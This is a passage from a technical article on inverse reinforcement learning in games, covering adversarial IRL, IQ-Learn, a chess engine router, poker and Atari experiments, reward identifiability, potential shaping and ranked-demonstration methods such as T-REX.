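Since π is known, the discriminator can improve only by adjusting f, which serves as the reward function. Suppose the expert plays a certain move in some position 40% of the time and the learner plays it 10% of the time. One training round then goes as follows.

1. The learner plays some games with its current policy.
2. The discriminator trains on a mixture of moves from these games and the expert's. If both players reach the position equally often, the best estimate for this move is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. To produce it, exp(f) must be 0.4.
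3. The program gives the learner a reward of log D − log(1 − D) for the move, which simplifies to f − log π. Here it is log 4, or about 1.39. A move that the learner plays more often than the expert gets a negative reward.
4. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy to collect more of this reward, so the learner plays the move more often.

Once the learner also plays the move 40% of the time, D is 0.5 and the reward is zero. Fu and colleagues show that when the policy is fully trained on the current f, improving the discriminator changes f in the same direction as maximising the likelihood would. In practice, the policy gets only a partial update in each round, which saves a lot of time but means that each network is trained against another that keeps changing.

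After successful training, f(s, a) equals the logarithm of the probability that the expert plays a in s, which behaviour cloning estimates directly. Fu and colleagues therefore propose a second version, which splits f into a reward that depends only on the state and a correction that accounts for the value of the states before and after the move. The split matters because several rewards can fit the same play, and some stop working when the environment changes.

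### From simulated robots to video games

Fu and colleagues tested the method mainly on simulated robots. Tucker and colleagues then tried it on two video games, the Atari racing game Enduro and Catcher, in which a paddle earns a point for each falling block it touches and loses one for each block that reaches the ground. The expert was a program trained on the true score, and the learner saw eight of the expert's games but not the score.

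Inverse reinforcement learning is harder in video games than with simulated robots. The video game state has 28,224 numbers, compared with 376 for a difficult simulated robot. The robot's reward also tends to change smoothly, whereas a single pixel can decide whether a shot in a video game scores. And when an expert sometimes dodges an obstacle to the left and sometimes to the right, a crude reward may favour both directions about equally, so the learner drives into the obstacle.

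The unmodified method scored a few points in Catcher and none in Enduro. Tucker and colleagues made three changes. They trained the discriminator on moves from several recent versions of the learner, instead of only the 1,024 steps from the latest one. They kept the average and spread of the reward constant from round to round. They trained a separate network to compress each screen into a short list of numbers before the discriminator saw it.

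With these changes, the best learners came close to the expert in Catcher, although results varied a lot between runs. The larger training set for the discriminator helped most, and compressing the screens made no difference. In Enduro, the learner scored some points but stayed far below the expert's score of 400 or more. It learned to accelerate and stay on the road, but it crashed into other cars.

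Tucker and colleagues also tested the discriminator on new games by the same expert. It often classified these as the learner's, so it had partly memorised the demonstrations, which numbered only eight. More training data from the learner reduced the problem but did not remove it. A discriminator that recognises particular screens gives the learner little guidance on how to play.

### Poker

*Hybrid-AIRL* (Silue, Amaya-Corredor and colleagues, 2026) applied adversarial IRL to heads-up limit hold'em, a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes. The demonstrations were more than a million decisions made in online games by strong amateurs and professionals, including a world champion. Players who fold don't show their cards, so the records contain no usable folds, and the program could learn only from checks, calls and raises.

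To test the reward separately from the policy learned with it, the researchers discarded that policy after IRL training and trained a new player on the inferred reward alone. They then played it against an otherwise identical program trained on the money won or lost in each hand, over a million simulated tournaments. Results are in thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two compulsory bets) per hand.

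| Reward used to train the player | Result against the player trained on winnings |
|---|---|
| Adversarial IRL | −693 ± 34 |
| Hybrid-AIRL | +96 ± 14 |

Professional poker players regard 50 thousandths of a big blind per hand as a sizable margin. A player who folded every hand would lose 750, the average of the half big blind paid in one seat and the whole one paid in the other. By these standards, the reward from plain adversarial IRL was almost useless.

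Hybrid-AIRL adds three things to the method:

- The policy's training objective includes a behaviour cloning term with weight α, which rewards it for predicting the expert's moves.
- The discriminator's objective can include a term with weight β, which pulls f towards the true reward on the expert's moves.
- Random noise distorts some of the learner's moves before the discriminator sees them. Without it, the cloning term would quickly make the learner so similar to the expert that the discriminator would rarely see a bad move.

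When β is above zero, training uses the true reward, so the program no longer infers the reward from behaviour alone. Silue and colleagues set β to zero for poker, so the +96 doesn't depend on the true reward. In MountainCar, a simple control task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, a β of about 0.25 improved the learned reward. An α of about 0.1 was enough for a large improvement there, but setting either weight to 1 hurt performance.

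In MountainCar, the reward inferred by plain adversarial IRL strongly favoured pushing right, so a player trained on it never learned to rock back and forth to build speed. Hybrid-AIRL's reward favoured different actions at different positions and speeds, and a new player trained on it reached the top.

The poker result is encouraging, but the opponent was a standard program from a software library, not a strong poker player. The tournament also did not include a player trained by behaviour cloning alone. Since cloning was one of the additions, the comparison cannot show how much the inferred reward contributed beyond cloning.

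Adversarial IRL treats the opponent as part of the environment. In *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) instead model both players in zero-sum games. They assume that each player responds to the other's strategy by choosing better actions more often, but not always, and that the reward is linear in known features. Under these assumptions, they work out when the observed play determines the reward.

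### IQ-Learn: one function in place of two

IQ-Learn removes the contest between the networks. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, train a single network to represent Q(s, a) and derive everything else from it:

- policy: π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)), summed over all actions b
- value: V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, b))
- reward: r = Q(s, a) − γV(s′)

Here s′ is the state after the action, and γ is a discount factor just below 1 that makes later rewards count slightly less. This version of Q is called "soft" because V is a smoothed maximum that depends on the Q of every action, not just the highest. Suppose an action has a Q of 1.5 and leads to a state with two possible actions, whose Qs are 1 and 0. The value of that state is log(2.72 + 1) = 1.31, and the policy chooses the better action there 73% of the time. If we ignore the discount, the reward for the original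 action is its Q minus the value of the next state, 1.5 − 1.31 = 0.19.

In the version Garg and colleagues used for Atari, training maximises

average of [ r − r²/(4α) ] over the expert's actions − (1 − γ) × average V of the starting states.

Here α sets how strongly the formula penalises large rewards, and it is unrelated to the α in Hybrid-AIRL. The formula closely resembles the maximum-entropy likelihood. It raises the reward of the expert's actions and uses the value of the starting state in place of log Z. In a one-player game without chance or discounting, this value exactly equals log Z, because it is the log of the sum of exp(total reward) over all possible games from that state. The network learns to estimate the value by making its estimates for neighbouring states consistent, which avoids having to list all the games.

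With 20 demonstrations per Atari game, IQ-Learn matched the expert in Space Invaders and came close in Pong and Breakout. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the expert scores 1, it scored three to seven times as much as the best earlier method in the comparison. Two adversarial methods were still near random play after a million steps. The results show that IRL can reach expert level from screen images, but since these games differ from Enduro, they don't establish whether IQ-Learn would have succeeded where Tucker and colleagues failed.

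The recovered reward was also accurate in at least one case, a simulated hopping robot, where its correlation with the true reward was 0.99. However, Garg and colleagues warn that the reward depends on how the environment behaves, so it can't simply be reused in a different environment.

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on the same idea and reports scores competitive with IQ-Learn's on the Atari games Pong and Space Invaders, using demonstrations from a program. Its method also produces a probability distribution over possible rewards, which indicates how uncertain the inferred reward is.

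Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?*, offer a rare comparison between IRL and the kind of training Bonanza used, applied to placing components on a computer chip. Using 50 expert layouts of a single chip, they trained one reward with IQ-Learn and another to score the expert's choice above a random legal alternative. The comparison-trained reward ranked the expert's choice first almost every time on that chip, but did much worse on a very different one, where IQ-Learn's reward was clearly more accurate. Bonanza compared the expert's move with every legal alternative, not a random one, so its evaluation function may have been less prone to this problem.

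High scores in Atari can come mostly from exploration rather than from the inferred reward. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) describes a learner that saw only about the first tenth of a demonstration in each of six Atari games and scored 5.33 times as much as the expert on average. The learner received an imitation reward plus bonuses for exploring. Without the imitation reward, it still scored 4.71 times as much as the expert, while an adversarial imitation method without the bonuses scored only 0.37 times as much.

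### Hexaïssa: learning the slope of the reward

Ngo and Do apply IRL to chess, with strong engines as the experts. They start from the maximum-entropy model, which gives

log p(τ) = R(τ) − log Z.

Z is the same for every game, so when a game changes slightly, the change in log p equals the change in R. The slope of log p is called the *score function*, which is unrelated to a game's score. A program that learns this slope from examples learns in which direction the reward increases, without computing Z.

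Chess moves are discrete, so a game cannot change by a tiny amount. Ngo and Do get round this in four steps.

1. A network compresses each game into a point in a continuous space, and a second network reconstructs the game from the point. Training separates games played by engines at deep settings from games played at shallow or hurried settings.
2. The program adds random noise to the points for the strong games and trains another network to undo it. To do so, this network must learn which direction leads back to where strong games are common, and that direction is the slope of log p.
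3. The reconstruction network translates slopes in the continuous space into slopes for whole games.
4. A final network learns a reward for each move, such that the total for a game has the right slope.

The training data consisted of 2 million games. The method doesn't use the true reward, which is the result of each game, but it does use information about which games came from the stronger settings. Ordinary demonstrations lack this information.

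Ngo and Do use the reward to train a router rather than a chess player directly. For each position, the router selects which of three engines, Stockfish, Leela Chess Zero or Obsidian, should choose the move, and at what setting. They tested the router with 150 opening lines and four time limits. They also replaced their reward with rewards from other IRL methods, keeping the rest of the system the same. The table gives average results against the three engines. The score, calculated from Ngo and Do's percentages, counts a draw as half a win.

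| How the router chooses an engine | Win | Draw | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 38.8% | 39.1% | 22.1% | 58% |
| By phase of the game (M2CTS) | 47.2% | 33.5% | 19.3% | 64% |
| T-REX reward, learned from ranked games | 52.1% | 31.4% | 16.5% | 68% |
| IQ-Learn reward | 53.5% | 30.8% | 15.7% | 69% |
| LS-IQ reward, a variant of IQ-Learn | 54.8% | 30.2% | 15.0% | 70% |
| EGME reward, a maximum-entropy method | 55.5% | 30.1% | 14.4% | 71% |
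| Hexaïssa reward | 58.5% | 29.0% | 12.5% | 73% |

A router that picks among engines at random should do about as well as those engines on average, but the one in the first row won far more often than it lost. It may have had access to stronger settings than its opponents, in which case some of Hexaïssa's lead over the single engines does not come from the reward.

Hexaïssa's headline results also need careful interpretation. Against Stockfish, it won 76% of its games with White and drew 82% with Black. But engine tournaments often use unbalanced openings to avoid too many draws, and in a game that Ngo and Do analyse in detail, White starts with an advantage equivalent to a pawn, which makes winning much easier.

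The comparison between rewards is fairer because everything else stayed the same. All five learned rewards did better than the two simpler rules, which is good evidence that a reward for each move helps the router. Hexaïssa's advantage over the next best reward is only about 20 Elo points by the standard formula, and the table gives no margins of error.

### Costs and gains compared with behaviour cloning

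Behaviour cloning needs only the recorded games. Most IRL methods also need a simulator in which the learner can play, and they must train a policy repeatedly while the reward is still changing. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) identifies this repeated training as the reason IRL takes so much computation. Even IQ-Learn, one of the faster methods, needed about 300,000 steps of play to learn an Atari game, though it also has an offline version that learns from the recordings alone.

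The extra work does not guarantee a better player. Tucker and colleagues report that Eiji Uchibe's earlier attempt to use IRL in video games rarely outperformed behaviour cloning. Researchers can also measure a cloned policy's accuracy on games left out of the training data, but they can judge an inferred reward only after training another player on it, as the poker experiment showed.

IRL's advantage is clearest when demonstrations are scarce. A cloned policy makes small errors, which lead to situations the expert never faced, where it makes larger errors. IRL learns from what each action leads to as well as from the expert's choices. Garg and colleagues compared the offline version of IQ-Learn with behaviour cloning on the same recordings in three simple control tasks. IQ-Learn did much better, and in one task it matched the expert with a single demonstration. Chess programmers rarely face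 such a shortage, since Lichess alone offers billions of games, although any one player's record is much smaller.

A reward can also be useful in itself. *Scouting By Reward* (2026) describes a system that learns a separate reward for each of several esports professionals and uses it to find new players whose style is similar to that professional's. A cloned policy could also measure similarity, by how often a candidate makes the professional's choices, but it could not serve as a goal for training another player.

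The strongest reason to infer a reward is that it may remain useful under new conditions, as piece values do in Chess960. Fu and colleagues tested this with a simulated four-legged robot. Under the original conditions, adversarial IRL did about as well as a method that imitates the expert without recovering a reward. After the researchers shrank and disabled the robot's front legs, the imitating policy could not move it forward and scored −58.8. A new policy trained on the inferred reward learned to turn the robot round and crawl on its hind legs. It scored 130.3, compared with 315.5 for a policy trained on the true reward. The inferred reward worked under the new conditions only when it depended on the state alone.

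## Why the games do not settle what the reward is

Many reward functions explain the same games equally well. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes the full set of rewards under which a given policy is optimal. The set always includes a reward of zero everywhere, which makes all moves equally good, so Nagy's moves are optimal and random moves would be too. A reward of 1 for every finished game, won or lost, has the same effect.

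*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) mentions another useless solution, which gives a positive reward for the expert's move in each position and zero for any other move. This only restates the expert's policy. Ng and Russell addressed the problem by picking the reward that separates the expert's policy most clearly from the alternatives. The programmer chooses that rule, and nothing in the games supports it.

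Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change which moves are best, so Hoki and Kaneko had to fix the total of Bonanza's piece values.

### Rewards that cancel out over a game

A less obvious change adds a different amount to each move. Take any function Φ that gives every position a number, and replace the reward R with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the next position and γ is the discount factor. Φ must be zero once the game is over. Researchers call Φ a potential and the change *potential shaping*. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that it never changes the optimal policy. They also proved that, apart from rescaling, any other change can make the resulting policy worse in some environment.

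The proof rests on a cancellation. Without discounting, the amounts added over a game of T steps are

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The value of Φ at each position between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so these terms cancel. Since Φ(s_T) is zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which is the same for every game from that starting position. With discounting, the terms cancel in the same way.

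The table applies this to Nagy's game against Metge. Φ is Black's winning chance on Lichess's curve, starting from 0.48 after White's first move.

| Part of the game, up to | Original reward | Added by shaping |
|---|---|---|
| 20...axb5 | 0 | +0.22 |
| 21...Qa7 | 0 | +0.12 |
| 24.Rf1 | 0 | −0.03 |
| 24...Rbc8 | 0 | −0.17 |
| 25...Qd7 | 0 | −0.12 |
| End of the game | 0.5 | −0.50 |
| Total | 0.5 | −0.48 |

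Nagy's total falls from 0.5 to 0.02. A win would have brought 0.52 and a loss −0.48, so the results differ by the same amounts as before.

Φ need not be as sensible as this one. Let Φ be 5 whenever Black has no queen and 0 otherwise. The new reward gives Black 5 points for losing the queen and subtracts them when the game ends. The two amounts cancel for a player who plans to the end of the game, so this reward explains Nagy's moves as well as the original does. But anyone who read it as a list of his preferences would conclude that he liked losing his queen.

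The cancellation only works for a player who looks ahead to the end of the game. If a program adds up R′ over the next few plies, and the game doesn't end within them, it gets Φ(leaf) − Φ(current position), so Φ serves as its evaluation function. With the winning chance as Φ, the program would play reasonable chess, but with the queen potential it would give its queen away. Two rewards that are equivalent for a perfect planner can therefore produce very different chess programs.

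### What the move frequencies reveal

Players who make mistakes reveal more about the reward than perfect players do. A perfect player's moves show only which move is best, but how often an imperfect player chooses a worse move also indicates how much worse it is. In the maximum-entropy model, a player chooses each move with a probability proportional to exp(Q/λ), where λ measures inconsistency. The player almost always finds the best move when λ is near zero and plays almost randomly when λ is large.

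Suppose players in some position choose three moves 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. Then

Q₁ − Q₂ = λ log(0.6/0.3) = 0.69λ

Q₁ − Q₃ = λ log(0.6/0.1) = 1.79λ.

The data fix only these differences. If λ is 1, the three Qs could be 0, −0.69 and −1.79, or 10, 9.31 and 8.21. If λ is 0.1, the second and third are only 0.07 and 0.18 below the first. Doubling both λ and the reward leaves every frequency unchanged, so we can't tell from the games how consistent the players are unless we already know the scale of the reward. Cao and colleagues assume λ is known.

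Even then, Q combines the reward for the move itself with the value of everything that follows. Cao and colleagues prove that we can choose any values v for the positions and find exactly one reward that fits both the values and the observed policy:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (average v of the next state).

The table shows three such rewards for the example, with λ and γ set to 1 and a current position worth 0.

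| Assumed values of the positions after the three moves | Reward for the 60% move | Reward for the 30% move | Reward for the 10% move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | −0.51 | −1.20 | −2.30 |
| −0.51, −1.20, −2.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 0, −3 | −2.51 | −1.20 | +0.70 |

All three rows predict the same 60%, 30% and 10% split between the moves. In the first, players like the popular move for its own sake. In the second, they care only about where it leads. In the third, the popular move is a sacrifice, with the lowest immediate reward and the highest future reward.

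### Why this matters when the rules change

As long as the game stays the same, it doesn't matter which row is right, because a player trained to plan with any of these rewards will choose the same moves. But suppose the popular move prepares castling, and a variant of chess then forbids castling. With the second reward, a program can recalculate where each move leads under the new rules and stop playing the move. With the first, the program keeps playing it, because that function still rewards the move itself.

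Cao and colleagues compare this to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 warning that a model fitted to people's behaviour under one government policy may fail once the policy changes, because people will adapt.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) considers rewards that may depend on the next state as well as on the current state and action. It proves that a reward that perfectly fits behaviour in the old environment can take any value in the new one wherever an action's possible outcomes or their probabilities change. Adversarial IRL uses a reward that depends only on the state to try to rule out such solutions.

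### Which demonstrations help

More games of the same kind don't reduce the ambiguity. Suppose there are 100 positions with 30 legal moves each, so the reward consists of 3,000 numbers. The probabilities in each position must add up to 1, so the policy has only 29 independent numbers per position, or 2,900 in all. A million extra games would make the estimates of those 2,900 numbers more precise but would still leave 100 of the reward's numbers undetermined.

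Games from players with the same aims in different circumstances can help identify the reward. Suppose one move earns an unknown amount x more than another now, and y more one step later, after which the game ends. A player with a discount factor of 0.9 values the first move x + 0.9y more than the second, and a player with a factor of 0.5 values it x + 0.5y more. Either player's games alone would leave x and y undetermined, but if the two players' move frequencies imply differences of 1.0 and 0.6, y must be 1 and x must be 0.1.

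Cao and colleagues extended this idea to whole environments, and Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a test that a program can run. Two experts share a reward but differ in their discount factors or in how the environment responds to their actions. Applying Cao's formula to both gives, for every state and action,

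λ log π₁(a | s) + v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s′)] = λ log π₂(a | s) + v₂(s) − γ₂E₂[v₂(s′)],

where E₁ and E₂ are averages over the next state in each environment. With S states, there are 2S unknown values. Adding a constant to the reward never affects behaviour in their setting, where play goes on forever, so at most 2S − 1 of these equations can be independent. Rolland and colleagues prove that the experts determine the reward, up to that constant, exactly when this maximum is reached.

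The condition was tested on a grid of 100 squares, with two experts in different environments. A random step replaced the chosen one 40% of the time in one environment and 20% of the time in the other. The two experts' policies were enough to recover the reward, as were those of two experts in the same environment with different discount factors.

For chess, this suggests that another million blitz games between equally matched players would add little, while games by the same players under different rules might add a lot. Varied opponents could also help, because the opponent's replies help determine the next position. But this would work only if the players adapted to each opponent and the program knew how each opponent tends to reply. Rolland and colleagues did not test board games, so these are inferences from their theorem.

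Some rewards stay hidden however many experts we watch. A reward for something no player can influence, like the weather, cannot affect behaviour, so a player who loves rain makes the same moves as one who hates it. In a windy version of the grid, each expert up to the fourth narrowed down the reward, and further experts added nothing. The inferred reward was still wrong, but it was good enough to train an optimal policy for winds that none of the experts had faced. Rolland and colleagues give the condition for this, which is that an expert in the new environment would add no information about the reward beyond what the earlier experts supplied.

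Restricting the form of the reward also helps. In a model of a company's investment decisions, the behavior of two experts was not enough to determine an unrestricted reward. When Rolland and colleagues assumed the reward was a weighted sum of three known features (sales, existing capital and new investment), the same behavior determined the weights exactly. Cao and colleagues show that changes in play as a deadline approaches can also reveal the reward, if the reward doesn't change over time, its value at the end is known, and the actions lead to sufficiently varied states. This could suit a timed video game better than chess.

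Learning only from the best players can leave parts of the reward unknown. Castro, Li and Zhang (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts*, give an example with three options. The expert always takes the best one, so a reward that rates the other two equally fits the expert's choices, even if one is far worse than the other. Grandmasters rarely leave a queen or a pawn undefended by accident, so their games contain little direct evidence that losing the queen is much worse than losing the pawn. Weaker players make both mistakes often, but a program can learn from these moves only if it knows or can work out that they are mistakes.

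### When the model of the player is wrong

All these results assume that the program has a correct model of how the players choose their moves. A program that models the players as optimal attributes every move to their preferences, including moves that have other causes. Metge was short of time after move 28, and a player short of time may choose a simple move to save time. If the data leave out the clock, that move looks like a preference for simple positions. A draw against a grandmaster was also an excellent result for Metge, and a player who would welcome a draw may exchange pieces to make one more likely. If the data leave out the ratings, the program may learn to reward exchanges for their own sake.

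*Data for IRL*, a forum post about learning human values from behaviour, separates poor planning from false beliefs. In its example of a false belief, a person takes a longer route because they don't know about a shortcut. A program that assumes they knew will look for something rewarding along the longer route. A chess player who overlooks a winning combination creates the same problem. The post also describes a task in which the player must fetch a key before opening a chest. When the data did not record whether the player had the key, maximum entropy IRL placed rewards along the path instead of learning what the key was for.

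Learning the player's weaknesses from the same games requires some assumption about the player that the games cannot supply. For example, a player who wants to lose and always picks the worst move for that purpose makes exactly the same moves as a perfect player who wants to win. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that a general preference for simple explanations is not enough to separate a player's goals from how the player plans.

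Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, computer scientists at Oxford, worked out how wrong that assumption can be before the inferred reward goes wrong too. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare three models:

- The optimal model assumes that the player always chooses a best move.
- The Boltzmann model assumes that better moves are more likely, and judges each move as if perfect play followed.
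- The maximum causal entropy model also makes better moves more likely, but judges each move as if the player will go on making the same kinds of errors.

They count an inferred reward as successful if it has the same optimal policies as the true reward or, more strictly, if it ranks all policies in the same order.

| Assumed model | Errors in the model that still give the right optimal policies | Errors that still give the right ranking of all policies |
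|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann | Any, if the best moves are always the likeliest | Wrong level of consistency only |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, with no simple description | Wrong level of consistency only |

The Boltzmann model can therefore tolerate occasional mistakes. Nagy's 24...Rbc8 does no harm if players like him usually find a better move in that position. But if most players at some level fall for a trap, the reward fitted to their games ranks falling for it as the best choice, and more games by similar players only reinforce that ranking.

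None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong description of the environment. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct reward, contrary to what they had expected in 2022. However small the error in the discount factor, the distance between the true and inferred rewards can reach 0.5 on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies identically, to 1. They regard this distance as very large.

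Because of potential shaping, a program that assumes the wrong discount factor can learn a misleading reward. Suppose the true discount factor is 0.99 but the program assumes 0.98. It may infer a reward that includes a potential of 1,000 for every position without queens, because the added terms cancel at 0.98. At 0.99 they don't cancel, and each such position carries a penalty of about 10 points, far more than the 1 point for winning.

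A small error in the observed policy can also hide which reward a player has. If one player gets 0.001 for winning and another gets 0.001 for losing, both play almost at random when λ is 1, so a slight error in measuring their move frequencies would make them impossible to tell apart.

These are worst cases. Experts don't play at random, and many learning methods penalise large rewards, which makes a potential of 1,000 unlikely. Under stronger assumptions about the player, the error in the reward grows only in proportion to the error in the model. Skalse and Abate object that an earlier analysis of this kind assumes that a single reward fits the data best, which is rarely true. They suggest limiting the set of possible rewards, though the smaller set must still contain the true reward. For example, errors in the discount factor do no harm if only one kind of event is rewarded. The usual reward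 in chess comes close to this, although heavy discounting could make a quick draw more attractive than a slow win.

### The opponent is part of the model

Inferring the reward from a two-player game also requires knowing what the player expected the opponent to do. Suppose a player can choose a solid move with an expected score of 0.5 or set a trap. The trap scores 0.9 if the opponent falls for it and 0.2 if not, so it is better if the opponent falls for it more than 43% of the time.

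A program may infer different rewards from the player's decision to set the trap, depending on what it assumes about the opponent. If it assumes a perfect opponent, the trap is worth only 0.2, so the player must get at least 0.3 from something else, perhaps a love of complications. If it assumes that the opponent falls for the trap half the time, the trap is worth 0.55, and wanting to win is enough to explain the decision. Ratings would help to choose between these assumptions, since a grandmaster facing a player rated 1885 has good reason to expect mistakes.

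When both sides choose at once, their strategies also provide too few numbers to determine all the unknown payoffs. Rock-paper-scissors has nine combinations of choices, each with its own payoff, but each player's strategy consists of only two independent numbers. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that play cannot generally determine the reward without further assumptions. One helpful assumption is that the game is zero-sum and the reward splits into a separate part for each player's action. Rock-paper-scissors does not meet this assumption because its payoff depends on the combination of actions. Liao and colleagues rely on different assumptions about the form of the reward and how the players respond to each other.

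Random strategies are also hard to infer from a small sample of moves. If a poker player bluffs in 6 of 20 similar hands, the true rate could easily be anything from 15% to 50%. *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Two-person Zero-sum Games* (2014) therefore treats the strategy as unknown instead of reading it directly from the moves. It adds that games that are not zero-sum may have several equilibria (pairs of strategies that are best replies to each other), and the inferred reward depends on which one the program assumes.

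### When an ambiguous reward is good enough

Much of this ambiguity may not matter to somebody who only wants a strong player. In Skalse and colleagues' formal version of this point, ambiguity does no harm if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. They find that most kinds of data, including demonstrations by players who follow the assumed model, meet this condition when the reward is used to train an optimal policy in the same environment. The condition is harder to meet when the aim is to understand what a person wants or to use the reward under new rules.

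In a comment on *Data for IRL*, a reader proposes a practical version of the test based on *regret*, which is how much true reward the trained player loses compared with the best possible player. The reader argues that if even slightly wrong assumptions about human planning cause large regret, the whole approach should probably be abandoned, because any model of human planning will be crude.

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a reward can also look accurate on the recorded games and still cause large regret. Training rewards the player for finding positions that score highly, which may be ones that the experts avoided and the data hardly cover. The poker reward that Silue and colleagues got from plain adversarial IRL was nearly useless even though the rules stayed the same.

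## Learning a reward from games ranked by quality

Games by weaker players can supply some of the information about the reward that expert games lack. Suppose a reward subtracts p points for each pawn a player loses by accident and q points for a queen. In game A the player loses neither, which fits any p and q that aren't negative, including zero for both. In game B the player loses a pawn by accident, and in game C a queen. If somebody ranks A above B and B above C, p must be positive and q must be larger than p. The person ranking the games doesn't have to say how much better one is than another. A programmer who discarded B and C as poor data would lose these constraints on p and q.

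Castro and colleagues built a method on this contrast. It sorts demonstrators into ranks and looks for feature weights that widen the gaps between neighbouring ranks as much as possible. They tested it on a 16-by-16 grid in which the even rows gave more reward than the odd ones, although the expert's routes did not reveal this. Given examples of three worse kinds of behaviour as well, the method learned a reward that favoured the even rows. The resulting policy did at least 20% better than one from Abbeel and Ng's method, which learned from the expert alone. The researchers also applied their method to taxi drivers in Hangzhou, ranked by how much of the day they drove without a passenger. A conference rejected the paper in 2011, and Castro, who posted it in 2019, would not submit it for review in its current form, so the grid result is best treated as an illustration.

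### How T-REX works

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) replaced hand-made features with a neural network that assigns a reward to each screen of a video game. The method, T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation), needs recordings of play ranked from worst to best, but doesn't need a record of the players' actions.

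1. Pick two recordings at random and cut a piece of the same length from each.
2. Add up the network's rewards over each piece. Call the total R₁ for the worse recording and R₂ for the better one.
3. Compute the probability that the second piece is better, P = exp(R₂) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)), and adjust the network to reduce the cross-entropy loss, −log P.
4. After many such pairs, fix the reward and train a policy on it with reinforcement learning.

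If the totals are 2 and 3, P is 20.09 / (7.39 + 20.09) = 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the network reverses the totals, P is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. A reward of zero everywhere gives every pair a P of 0.5, so it fits the data worse than any reward that usually ranks the pieces correctly. P depends only on the difference between the totals, as in the Elo formula, which uses different units. A lead of 1 in total reward corresponds to 174 rating points.

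The first three steps are ordinary supervised learning and need no simulator. T-REX trains the policy only once, unlike most IRL methods. It doesn't need anyone in the recordings to play well.

Cutting a dozen recorded games into pieces produces thousands of training examples, but it makes the labels noisier, because a good player can play badly for a while. For most games, Brown and colleagues used 6,000 pairs of pieces and had the piece from the better recording start no earlier than the piece from the worse one. This encourages a reward that rises as the game progresses. In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, the learned reward was highest for a screen with many bricks already gone. The game awards points only when a brick breaks, so the learned function looks more like an evaluation function than like the score.

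### Results on Atari games

The demonstrations for each game were 12 recordings of a program at different stages of its training. The researchers ranked them by score and hid the score from the reward network. For comparison with the demonstrations, the last column of the table gives the average score of an expert game tester. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) used this tester's games for a different method.

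| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | Expert tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 16,204 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 38 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 641 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 71,023 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −8 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 89,210 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 74,374 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | no games |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games and more than doubled its score in four. These scores are averages for the best of three training runs. But the demonstrations were weak, and T-REX outscored the tester only in Breakout and Pong. In Seaquest, its score was about 1% of the tester's.

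T-REX's largest improvement, in Q*bert, is poor evidence that the learned reward was accurate, because the reward did not predict the scores of better games well. The policy had learned to earn points repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, a tactic that no demonstration contained. In Pong, the reward was higher for long, close games. T-REX scored nothing in Hero, where the player explores a maze with several objectives.

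T-REX had the same trouble with mazes when Brown and colleagues used recordings of human novices. It beat the best novice in Q*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball. But it scored less than half as much as the best novice in Ms Pacman, and it scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, where the best novice scored 2,600.

T-REX can learn from an imperfect ranking. With a simulated hopping robot, it still worked when up to about 15% of the pairs were in the wrong order. The researchers also paid online workers to compare the Atari recordings. The workers' majority choice matched the true order in 59% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. Enduro had the least accurate ranking, and T-REX's score on it fell from 587 with the true ranking to almost zero with the workers' ranking.

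For the robots, ranking the recordings by date worked about as well in most cases, because the program that made them improved over time. A chess player's early and late games might be ranked the same way, though ratings would be more direct. There is little evidence from chess so far. In Ngo and Do's engine router, T-REX produced the weakest of the five learned rewards.

### Rankings made by adding noise

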